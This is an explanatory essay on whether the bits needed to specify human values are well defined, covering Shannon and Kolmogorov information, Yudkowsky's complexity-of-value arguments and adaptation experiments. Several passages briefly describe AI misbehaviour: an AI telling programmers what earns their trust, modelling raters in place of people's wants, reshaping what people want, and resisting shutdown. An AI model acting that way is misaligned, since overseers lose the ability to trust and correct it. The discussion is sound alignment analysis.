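# Is the number of bits needed to specify human values well defined?

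## Two meanings of a bit, and the claim about human values

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers, or people more generally, want. Developers work on it largely through feedback. People compare two answers and pick the better one, or a program marks an attempt as a pass or a fail, and training pushes the system toward whatever scored well. One recurring argument against relying on feedback is that it supplies far fewer bits of information than human values contain, so it cannot specify those values, and a system trained on it will probably end up with goals its makers did not want.

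The argument compares the number of bits in feedback with the number needed to specify human values. An upper limit on the first number is easy to work out. Writers disagree about the size of the second, but most assume it exists. Whether it does depends partly on what "bit" means. The argument uses both Claude Shannon's bits, which measure reports of random events, and Andrei Kolmogorov's, which measure descriptions of single objects.

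### The argument in bits

In *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a vast space of possible solutions, few of them acceptable. One bit of information cuts a space of possibilities in half, and he sees the central challenge as getting enough bits about human values to narrow the space to solutions compatible with those values.

The claim that human values take many bits to specify is older. In an encyclopedia-style entry on "complexity of value", last updated in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that must do the right things without looking at humans any further, so everything it will ever want must already be in it when its makers finish. He argues that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and he calls what people want AIs to want "complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense".

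Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares how many bits a language model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token gives it at most about 16 bits, and by Ord's estimate about 3 once the model is good at guessing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a whole task and then learns only whether it succeeded. An attempt can run to 10,000 tokens, or to a million, and yields at most one bit. Ord warns that all these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. Ord is mostly concerned with training for skills such as mathematics and programming, but the one-bit limit also applies to a thumbs-up from a person.

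*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version that covers both sides. A designer has a true reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the designer wants it. The designer sends the AI a message of k bits, perhaps a file of human choices, and the AI builds a proxy reward function from the message and maximises it. The paper shows that k must be at least the information the proxy carries about the true function. It then shows that, under its conditions, a very capable AI stays safe only if this information is enormous. Its example is a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Writing down a single acceptable future for the agent might take terabytes, and since any particular future will probably turn out to be unattainable, the designer also has to supply fallbacks, perhaps millions or billions of them. The main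 theorem assumes that the AI learns nothing about any other outcome from finding out how good one outcome is. This is a severe assumption, and a second theorem relaxes it only partly, by letting the AI generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not at all between them.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) attributes the limit to the human who supplies the labels. A person turns values into judgments and judgments into labels, and information can be lost at both steps. Suppose there are M candidate sets of values, each calling for a noticeably different action, and this channel carries C bits about which one is right. Then the system's expected error has a lower bound proportional to 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M, whenever that expression is positive. Cao concludes that more labels cannot reduce the error below this bound while C and M stay fixed.

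These writers do not all count the same thing. Yudkowsky's number is the length of a description. Marklund and colleagues measure how much uncertainty about the true reward function the message removes. This requires a prior, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to the possible targets before it sees any feedback. Cao's log₂ M is the number of bits needed to pick one candidate out of M equally likely ones. Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, counts the communication a group of agents needs to agree approximately on a list of objectives, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, counts demonstrations of good behaviour, and says "we are doomed" if complex values need at least 20 billion of them.

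### Bits from a random source

Shannon information, or entropy, is the average number of bits it takes to report the outcome of a random source to someone who knows the probabilities. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)).

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates this with a race between eight horses. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the remaining four, 1/64. Numbering the horses from one to eight would take three bits to report each winner. A code that is shorter on average gives the favourite the codeword 0, the next three horses 10, 110 and 1110, and each outsider a six-bit codeword. Over many races, its reports average two bits. This equals the entropy of the race, and no code that a receiver can decode unambiguously has a lower average.

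A person's 1,000 yes-or-no judgments carry at most 1,000 bits, and they carry that many only if yes and no are equally likely to the listener each time, even given all the earlier answers. If the listener can predict each answer at odds of 90 to 10, each carries an average of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.469 bits, so all 1,000 carry about 469. At 99 to 1, they carry about 81. Ord makes the same point about pass-or-fail training, where an attempt yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time.

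The entropy of a set of labels depends on the probabilities the listener assigns to them, so a listener who already knows the labeller's tastes gets fewer bits from the same thousand answers. A different quantity, the mutual information between labels and values, measures how much the labels reveal about the labeller's values. For example, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes an inattentive labeller whose answers are as random as possible but carry almost no information about reward.

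### Bits in a single object

A description length is the number of bits in a description that lets a given decoder reproduce an object. For a compressed photograph, it is the size of the file, and the decoder is the software that opens it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops, however long it takes to run. Here the description is the program, and the decoder is a general-purpose computer.

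A string of a million zeros and a record of a million fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, are both a million bits long. A program to print the zeros needs only a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. For the coin tosses, there is usually no better program than one that contains the whole record and prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show why in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting. There are 2^m strings of m bits but fewer than 2^m descriptions shorter than m bits, so some strings have no shorter description. Fewer than one in a thousand of all million-bit strings have a program that saves more than ten bits.

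Entropy does not distinguish these two strings. A million tosses of a fair coin produce all zeros with probability 2^−1,000,000, the same as any other sequence, and the entropy of the tosses is a million bits whatever comes up. Bédard gives a more practical example, in which Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits of π. If she bases her code on probabilities estimated from the digits, she will find all ten about equally common and need more than 33 billion bits. Or she can send a formula for π and the number of digits she wants, and Bob's computer can calculate them. Human values look more like the digits of π than like the horse race, in that nobody has a long run of draws from which to estimate their probability.

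Grünwald and Vitányi extend K from strings to functions. They define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any input, to any requested precision. A reward function has a Kolmogorov complexity in this sense if some program computes it.

All this assumes a decoder that starts with only its programming language. Conditional description length is the number of extra bits needed to describe an object to a decoder that already has some other information. The Kolmogorov version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, without counting the bits in y. Having y can make the shortest program much shorter, and can lengthen it by at most a small constant, since a program can ignore y. For example, let x be the record of a million coin tosses and y the same record with every zero and one swapped. K(x) is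 almost certainly close to a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of an instruction to swap them back.

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that goodness isn't necessarily simple just because some language models seem to represent how good or bad something is along a single direction in their internal activity. A model probably has only one direction, or a few, for "elephant" too, but no one could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number can be that short because the model already contains the rest of the information about elephants.

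### Code lengths and prior probabilities

Bits of description and probabilities can be converted into each other. In Bédard's race, a horse with a 1/8 chance of winning has a three-bit codeword, and 1/8 is 2^−3. The conversion from code to probability works for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver always knows where each one ends. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^−L for all the codewords, where L is a codeword's length, add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. A code therefore gives a prior in which an object with an L-bit codeword has probability 2^−L, and a prior gives a code in which an object of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

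The standard definition of K allows only programs that mark their own end in this way, so the same conversion applies to K. Choosing a programming language for measuring K therefore also means choosing a prior that favours objects with short programs in that language.

Saying that human values take a billion bits in some code is therefore the same as saying that a learner with the matching prior gave them a probability of 2^−1,000,000,000 before any feedback. The bit counts in the formal papers follow the same rule. Each of Cao's M candidates has probability 1/M and needs log₂ M bits. In the simple case that Marklund and colleagues use to interpret their theorem, identifying a safe outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in a million is safe, that is about 20 bits.

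When a source is simple, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outcomes is also close to its entropy. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) explains why. The shortest programs for the outcomes form a code, and no code can have an average length below the entropy, so the average Kolmogorov complexity can't be lower than the entropy. Putting a decoding program for the best Shannon code in front of each codeword gives a program for each outcome, so the average exceeds the entropy by at most roughly the length of the decoder. For a biased coin the decoder is short, and Grünwald and Vitányi find that a long record of 90-to-10 answers has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 0.469 bits per answer. A source that takes a long program to describe may need a long decoder, so its entropy and average Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly. The average also doesn't give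 the complexity of any single outcome.

### What "the bits in human values" leaves open

Some writers have estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of human values. Roger Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* puts it between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes, which would fit on a USB stick. Dearnaley acknowledges that the estimate is rough and is unusually open about the assumptions behind it. This makes it a convenient example of what someone has to specify before "the Kolmogorov complexity of human values" refers to a number at all.

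- The target, meaning the object to specify. "Human values" might be one person's wishes, or what most people would approve of after reflection, or everything that medicine and psychology know about treating people well. Dearnaley settles on what an AI would have to know about humans before one could trust it to, say, cure cancer without doing something terrible along the way.
- The reference language, meaning the programming language or universal machine in which one counts program lengths. A change of language shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, but the constant is there, and Grünwald and Vitányi remark that a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". Dearnaley counts bytes of DNA and bytes of illustrated textbooks and names no language.
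- The time the decoder may take. K allows any amount, and no program can compute it for every string. With unlimited computing power, Dearnaley argues, the human genome and some data about crops and climate would be enough, around ten gigabytes, because a computer could simulate whole human societies and study them. Dearnaley then sets this figure aside, since an AI only somewhat cleverer than people could not unpack such a description.
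- The tolerance, meaning how far a specification may depart from the target and still count as a match, under some stated measure of distance. Dearnaley's low figure comes from books on parenting and zookeeping. It buys a standard of care at which the charges mostly survive, and Dearnaley asks how bad it would be to have human values 99.9% right.
- What the decoder already knows. Dearnaley lets the AI have a language model and a copy of the internet free of charge and counts only what comes on top. A 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, relies on a similar allowance to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on so few bits: it succeeds where the behaviour that the trainers want is only a few bits away from what the pretrained model already does, and it could not teach a model language from scratch.

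## The case that human values take many bits

Dearnaley's estimate is a rare attempt to put a number on the claim, which is usually supported by thought experiments. The best known comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will see heads. For goals that come in degrees, the user supplies a "future function", which gives each outcome a probability of a reset, lower for better outcomes. The device has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so the user has to specify outcomes through its 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. Whatever the user specifies then comes about by some physically possible route.

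### A mother in a burning building

The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in. The user shows the scanners a photograph of her, has the software pick out her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air, which makes a reset unlikely because she is now far from the centre.

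The device does have a safeguard, a regret button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it, so the safeguard does nothing.

If the user rules out explosions by making a reset near certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, the mother instead falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then adds more conditions to the wish, each of which rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The mother must get outside the building, but not through an explosion, through the walls crumbling so that the building no longer has boundaries, or through a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire is out.

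Asking for her to survive, rather than to be far from the building, helps but still leaves out most of what the user cares about. The user would prefer a rescue without burns to one with them, and a fireman at the door to a giant purple monster that saves her but leaves her traumatised. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island would be better than death but worse than getting her home. The user would regretfully accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a stranger's. The user might also have to judge whether saving her would justify the death of a convicted murderer who tries to help, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. The user can't know in advance which of these judgements will matter, because that depends on how the device gets her out.

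Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a brain is not infinitely complicated, so some finite message would describe every judgement a person would make, but he denies that the message is therefore short.

### Long tables and short rules

The story is a good argument against writing wishes as lists of exceptions, but it is weaker evidence about the length of the shortest description of what the user wants, because a short rule can generate a long list.

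A process with a short description can have more results than anyone could list. Yudkowsky compares the patches to the work of a programmer who teaches a computer arithmetic one fact at a time (fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one). The programmer will never finish, yet a program that adds takes only a few lines. He also compares the wish to a chess machine with a stored move for every possible position. No one could build that table, though the rules of chess fit on a page. The user who keeps patching the wish about the mother is also listing the results of a process instead of describing the process itself. The endless patches therefore don't show how long a description of the process behind the user's judgements would be.

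Endless patches imply a long description only if the judgements do not all come from one or a few simple principles. The 2007 post asserts this, claiming that people value many things and that these do not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. The questions about the dog and the fugue are meant to make this plausible, and they have some force, since the answer to one doesn't seem to settle the next. But a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and suffering would answer all of them by asking how much of each would result.

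The remark about the brain gives only an upper limit. A complete description of someone's brain would, given the same inputs, reproduce all of that person's judgements, so specifying the judgements can't take more bits than describing the brain. Most of those bits may have nothing to do with values, because a brain also stores things like how to ride a bicycle and memories of smells.

### What an AI wants and what it can predict

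The post is about the algorithmic complexity of human values. In a note added at the top in May 2024, Yudkowsky says this complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects what developers would have to get a superintelligence to want. He writes that people were citing the post as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had once expected superintelligent machines to have great trouble understanding or predicting human values. He calls this claim obviously false and points out that the post's example doesn't involve an AI.

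The original text supports this reading. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so its failures can't be failures of understanding. The post also says that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the wisher's criteria for judging. The wisher could just tell such a genie "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or say nothing. The wish's conditional description length is tiny given the genie, but a description that had to work without the genie would need to include the whole morality.

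A description of human values is about the same length whether it is used as a predictor or as a goal. A program that correctly predicts every judgement a person would make is itself a description of those judgements, so if it takes a billion bits as a predictor, it takes about a billion as a goal. If a model can already predict the judgements, though, its developers have to supply only the bits that would turn that part of the model into its goal. The note defends the claim that the total is large, but it does not estimate how many bits the developers would still have to supply.

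### Many values, and long definitions of each

Yudkowsky's 2016 encyclopedia-style entry *Complexity of value* states the idea as a thesis: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences." The word "non-meta" excludes instructions such as "find out what people want and do that", which are short because they leave the content for the AI to discover.

The complexity of value thesis builds on the orthogonality thesis, according to which an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality alone wouldn't make a good AI hard to build. If the code for acting well were little longer than the code for maximising the amount of diamond in the universe, a careful developer could just write it. According to the complexity of value thesis, no code that short is available.

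The entry derives this from three propositions. One, the fragility of value, is about how much of the value a small error in the specification destroys. The other two are about the specification's length. The "intrinsic complexity" proposition is that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. To make this plausible, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, activity, knowledge, beauty, friendship, the just distribution of goods, adventure, novelty and a good reputation.

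Yudkowsky argues that we can't shorten the list by treating some entries as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. Freedom tends to make people happier, but a very powerful agent that wanted only happiness would have no use for it. The agent would produce an enormous number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. Freedom seems like a means to happiness only until one considers this more effective one. Anyone who finds that future bad must value something besides happiness. The argument fails for committed hedonists, who won't find it bad.

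Yudkowsky says Frankena's list would not fit into one page of Python code. The list has fewer than 80 words, so even if every entry is independent, most of that length must come from the definitions. He doubts that terms like these have short definitions that separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones. He illustrates this with an AI that has to learn what "worthwhile happiness" is. It first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person in a simulated world. The programmers then say that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each step needs more explanation because the earlier answers did not settle it. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" but says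 it may still help the intuition. He considers it impossible to write a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, and he thinks a rule for worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard to write.

We can expect a description of human values to be long both because people value many separate things and because each of those things needs a long definition. Even if Jeremy Bentham was right that pleasure is the only good, a machine would still need a long definition to tell pleasure from a rising reward counter. But concepts that have nothing to do with values, such as "cat", need long definitions too. Software can recognise cats without anyone having written that definition, because developers trained it on labelled pictures. Similarly, an AI that has learned concepts like "friendship" and "pain" in order to understand the world already has much of what it needs to define the things people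 value. For such an AI, the part of the description that is specific to values is which concepts count, and how much.

### The comparison with factual reasoning

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual questions. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit, which snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against whom. The same brains later worked out how planets move, and then general relativity. He argues that this was possible because all factual questions share a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. An AI that learns to answer enough varied factual questions will probably pick up this core, and will then do well on questions unlike any it has seen.

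He argues that values have no such core, so an AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on a very different problem D. He also says developers should worry about an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source, because it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

The two sides of this comparison don't quite match. The method for finding facts is short, but a description of the facts it finds would be as long and messy as anything in ethics. For example, no brief formula lists the poisonous snakes. The equivalent for values would be a method for inferring what people value from evidence about them. That method might also be short, but it would be one of the "meta" solutions that the thesis sets aside.

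Facts and values still differ in how mistakes get corrected. An AI with a wrong theory of gravity will make wrong predictions, so it has a reason to fix the theory whatever its goals are. An AI with the wrong values gets no such correction unless it already wants to take people's judgements as evidence of what it should do. This difference makes values harder to instil than facts, but it would exist even if the correct values took only a few hundred bits to write down.

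### Do most strings resist compression?

The "incompressibility" proposition holds that attempts to reduce these many values to a very simple principle fail, and that no simple instruction to an AI will happen to produce outcomes of high value. The entry gives a mathematical reason, which is that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be described much more briefly. Yudkowsky says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can be compressed to 990 bytes.

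The entry's bound of one in 1,024 is true but far too loose. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2^7921 descriptions of at most 990 bytes (7,920 bits). The share of 1,000-byte strings with such a description is therefore below 2^−79, or about one in 6 × 10^23. One in 1,024 is the bound for saving more than ten bits, so the entry may have confused bits with bytes.

The counting argument looks much stronger with the corrected number, but its weakness is that it counts all strings equally, so it applies to a string drawn at random, as if by 8,000 tosses of a fair coin. Human values did not come about that way, and neither did most of the strings that people use. Ordinary compression software usually shrinks a plain-text English novel to less than half its size, which, by the counting argument, is virtually impossible for a random string of the same length.

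Treating human values as a typical 1,000-byte string means starting from a prior on which every such string is equally likely, which already assumes that values can't be compressed. Someone who thinks that values come from a few principles, or from a fairly simple process, will reject that assumption and so has no reason to be persuaded by the result.

The 1,000 bytes are also a placeholder for the length of an exact specification of worthwhile happiness. That much Python would easily fit on one page, and the entry says one page is too small for Frankena's list.

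The other evidence that human values are incompressible is that past attempts to reduce them to a simple principle have failed. Yudkowsky mentions Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to increasing the compression of sensory information. He concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that every such proposal must fail. These failures are better evidence than the counting argument, because they concern human values rather than strings in general. They make a one-line principle unlikely, but they don't show whether a specification would take ten kilobytes or ten gigabytes, because nobody has proposed and tested one of either size.

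### What would make the thesis true

The entry gives a "truth condition" that is more careful than the slogans. Complexity of value is true if, relative to workable and acceptable ways of developing AI, there is no reliably knowable way to specify preferences of low algorithmic complexity for an AI so that running it achieves enough of the possible value. The condition applies only to "object-level" preferences, which specify what is good directly rather than how the AI should find out.

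The thesis could be true even if human values had low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a very short program could specify them. It would be enough that people could not find the program, could not trust it, or lacked the computing power to run it. Yudkowsky allows for this with the example of a 100-state machine that finds value by re-running whole evolutionary histories. The same entry's statement that the things people want AIs to want are complicated "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense" is therefore stronger than the thesis requires.

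"Enough" value also has no fixed meaning. The entry mentions 90% of the potential value, or even 20%, and a specification could achieve 20% without achieving 90%. It also says that no one can settle the matter for certain without a sufficiently definite account of what makes something right. It gives the example of reflective equilibrium, the set of judgements someone would reach by adjusting their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two agree.

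The condition also doesn't define how many bits count as "low", and different arguments depend on very different thresholds. An AI whose goals came from 100 coin tosses would hit a particular 100-bit target about once in 10^30 tries, so even a modest length rules out getting human values by luck. But a person could type 100 bits in a minute or two, or convey them by answering 100 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The argument that feedback can't carry enough information works only if the target is millions or billions of times longer. Neither text shows that specifying human values takes that many bits.

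### The claim in 2025 and 2026

More recent writers also repeat the claim without measuring it. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that AI systems should do narrow, well-specified jobs. They define a formal specification as a program that checks whether a given program does what it should, and measure its complexity by the length of the shortest such program. For many tasks, they write, "it is conjectured" that the specification would take at least a million lines of code, but they don't say who conjectured this or how to test it.

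At 40 characters a line, a million lines come to 40 megabytes, a little less than half of Dearnaley's lowest estimate for human values. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues have in mind tasks like recommending content, drafting emails and translating. They support the conjecture with two long documents, the standards for web languages such as HTML and the European Union's AI Act. The Act is 144 pages long and, they say, still far from formal. At 3,000 characters a page, it is about a hundredth of the length in the conjecture. A formal version would surely be longer, but nobody has written one, so we don't know by how much.

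El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying how people should decide, since they cannot specify the right decision. Societies never managed to list the correct punishment for every crime, so they wrote constitutions with rules for making and changing the law. As a software example, the paper cites a system for allocating food donations in which donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all have a say. Each can write a model of their preferences or let the program learn one. This is a "meta" solution in Yudkowsky's sense. El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn to it for much the same reason that he excludes it from his thesis, which is that the rules for deciding can be far shorter than the decisions.

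*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences and argues that no one could list them all. Someone choosing a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability, bulk and sustainability, the effort of getting it, and whether the seller deserves support. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, it would be unclear how to score an option on each, how to weight the scores, and whether the scores can be added at all. People also rely on most of their values without noticing.

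The paper gives a better reason than random strings do for expecting values to have many independent parts. In Heylighen's account, natural selection built up layers of internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it kills the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Later layers anticipate harm from further away, as when someone sees a thorn bush and walks around it. Taste, pain, hormones, fear, attachment and social norms each cover part of the problem, and nothing combines them into a single score. If this is right, a description of human values would have to cover many separate mechanisms, although some, such as the immune system, are hardly values in the ordinary sense.

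The large numbers in Heylighen's paper count options, not the bits needed to specify human values. He calculates that a chess game of 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each has 30^60 possible courses, and that a question has 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, and concludes that no one could evaluate them all. But picking out one of the 10^2000 answers takes only about 6,644 bits, less than a kilobyte. A table with a score for every answer would be unimaginably long, but as with addition, the length of the table doesn't determine the length of the rule that fills it in. People can judge answers they have never seen before with a finite brain.

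Heylighen also thinks that language models have picked up these values without anyone listing them. A model that learns to continue human text learns that "Killing innocent people is" probably continues with "wrong" or "evil", because the people who wrote the text thought so. If so, human values could take many bits to specify, but developers would still have to supply only a few of them.

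## The case that few bits are needed once shared knowledge is counted

A developer who wants an AI to have human values usually starts with a language model that can already predict fairly well what people will praise or condemn. On one view, the relevant measure is therefore conditional description length, the number of extra bits needed to specify human values to a system that already models people.

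*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a speculative blog post, proposes that human values are mainly concepts expressed in language, which people learn largely from how others use words. It also suggests that cruder reward signals in the brain help tie these concepts to behaviour. If so, a language model could learn the same concepts from the same language, though this alone would not tie them to its behaviour.

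### One behaviour, two lengths

Suppose developers have a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, each stored in 8 bits. They keep these fixed and get the behaviour they want by training 100 additional 16-bit numbers. Anyone who already has the model can reproduce the result from those 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Someone who has only a computer also needs the model, which takes another 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes.

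Both figures are lengths of a description of the same behaviour, and they differ by a factor of 40 million because they assume different decoders. Someone who calls the behaviour complex because of the larger figure is therefore not contradicting someone who calls it simple because of the smaller one. Both figures are also upper limits. Most of the 64 billion bits probably concern things like French grammar and the capital of Peru, and a cleverer method might produce the same behaviour with fewer than 1,600 extra bits.

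The argument that feedback carries too little information depends heavily on which figure is used. A few thousand thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can carry 1,600 bits but nowhere near 64 billion. Whether pretraining really saves developers from having to supply the larger number is a separate dispute.

### Pointing at goals that the AI does not yet know

Alignment researcher Abram Demski describes another way to shorten a specification in *The Pointers Problem*, which clarifies an earlier post by Wentworth. Demski assumes that developers can't realistically give a system human values in full. They might instead give it a compressed pointer, a small amount of information that "points at" human values so that the system does its best to learn them. An agent can have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, much as a new assistant can set out to help an employer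 before learning what the employer wants. The agent's goal could then be much simpler than the goals of the people it serves.

The 100 trained numbers in the example pick out something the model already contains. Demski's agent may not yet contain what its pointer refers to and has to learn the rest from people, so the pointer is short only in a world with people to learn from. The pointer is also a "meta" solution of the kind that Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis excludes, so the thesis can be true even if the pointer is short.

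Demski sees several difficulties with this idea, most of them not about length. Developers first have to say which part of a person the pointer should pick out. Much work on value learning assumes that a loss function, the formula that scores a system's errors during training, can lead the AI to split a person into wants, beliefs and irrational habits. The AI would then combine the wants with better beliefs and reasoning. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that standard machine learning can't find this split. Even an AI that prefers simple explanations can easily settle on the exact opposite of what the person wants.

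The AI may also have no concept of the thing people care about. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another. If people can only think of it as one condition, and an AI tracks every one of the linked problems but has no concept that unites them, a short pointer cannot convey the people's wish to be rid of depression, because nothing in the AI's model corresponds to it. The AI should not convince them that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it adopted their cruder picture. Demski suggests that it should use whichever models people would believe track the things they care about, as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed the patient is. A missing concept removes the saving in bits, because someone then has to describe either the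 concept or a way to translate it.

A pointer to whatever people want also gives the AI a reason to change what they want into something easier to provide. One remedy is to have the AI always serve the person as they currently are, so its goal changes whenever theirs does. Another is to have it serve the person as they were when they switched it on, but it might then work against their later wishes, including a wish to shut it down. Adding the word "now" or a date to the pointer takes only a few bits, but the two versions could behave very differently.

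In a reply under the post, Demski explains why feedback may fail to convey even a very short pointer. Feedback that scores only a system's outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the process that produces the feedback. "What people want" and "what the raters will approve" might both be easy to pick out in a good model of people, and telling a decoder which of the two to use would take a single bit. But if both lead to the same behaviour in every case the raters see, no number of ratings will supply that bit.

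### What experiments with trained models have measured

No program can compute conditional description lengths in general, but adapting a trained model and counting the bits in the change gives an upper limit for one model and one task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, formally defines the length being bounded. In the paper, a task consists of possible inputs with their probabilities, possible outputs, and a rule that scores each output. The task's complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. Its conditional complexity is the same length when the program can also use a trained model's weights, which don't count toward its length. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task.

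To apply this definition to human values, someone would first have to write down a range of situations and a rule for scoring conduct in them. A complete scoring rule would already specify human values. The definition therefore works best for tasks such as arithmetic, where people agree on which answers are right.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, translation into French and following instructions. To adapt the models, they built short programs that stored compressed training examples, a small set of trained weights, or a compressed prompt. They counted the bits in the program and its data but not in Python or its libraries. On the mathematics test, GSM8K, no model scored above 29.6% before adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits brought the largest one to 72.2%. Getting it to 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly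 275 times as many.

The number of bits needed also depended on how much training the model had already had. After pretraining alone, the 3-billion-parameter model needed about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, to reach its best score on GSM8K, 58.4%. After its makers trained it further to be a useful assistant, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. Part of the reason may be that this further training included GSM8K's practice problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so they couldn't calculate how much information the models contain about these tasks.

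*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an even shorter adaptation. The method freezes a model and adds an update to its weights, built from fixed matrices and a few trained numbers that many parts of the model share. With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With the same number of parameters trained on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83%.

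Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that training changed only its style, such as by making its answers longer. Their other results fit this. In a second set of experiments, they quote a score of 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model before any adaptation, so training 13 numbers added less than four points. The gain was larger on harder problems, where the average score over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the parameters were trained. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. All the tests were in mathematics, and they don't claim that the result carries over to other fields.

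Research on safety judges, models that decide whether another model's answer is acceptable, comes closer to human values. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, prove upper limits on how often such a judge will be wrong. Their proof uses the judge's Kolmogorov complexity given a decoder that includes the frozen base model, and a shorter code gives a stronger guarantee. In one example, they train a single number for each of the 32 layers in Llama-Guard-3-8B. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for every layer would bring the total to 576 bits, but sharing one scale across all layers reduces it to 80.

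Eighty bits can store only ten characters of ordinary text. But Llama Guard was already a safety judge before anyone adapted it, so the 80 bits describe an adjustment to a new set of guidelines, not the idea of harm itself. The guarantee also covers only prompts and answers from the same source as the sample Lamb and colleagues used to calculate it, so we can't infer from it how the judge would handle new kinds of situations.

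### Dimensions, samples and bits

Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (January 2026) argues that values are simple because they have few dimensions. In Zarncke's view, we can hope to align AI with human values only because evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour locally. Zarncke thinks an AI would need an impossible number of examples to learn values with a thousand independent dimensions. Other writers use the size of the genome as an upper limit on the length of a description of whatever values people inherit.

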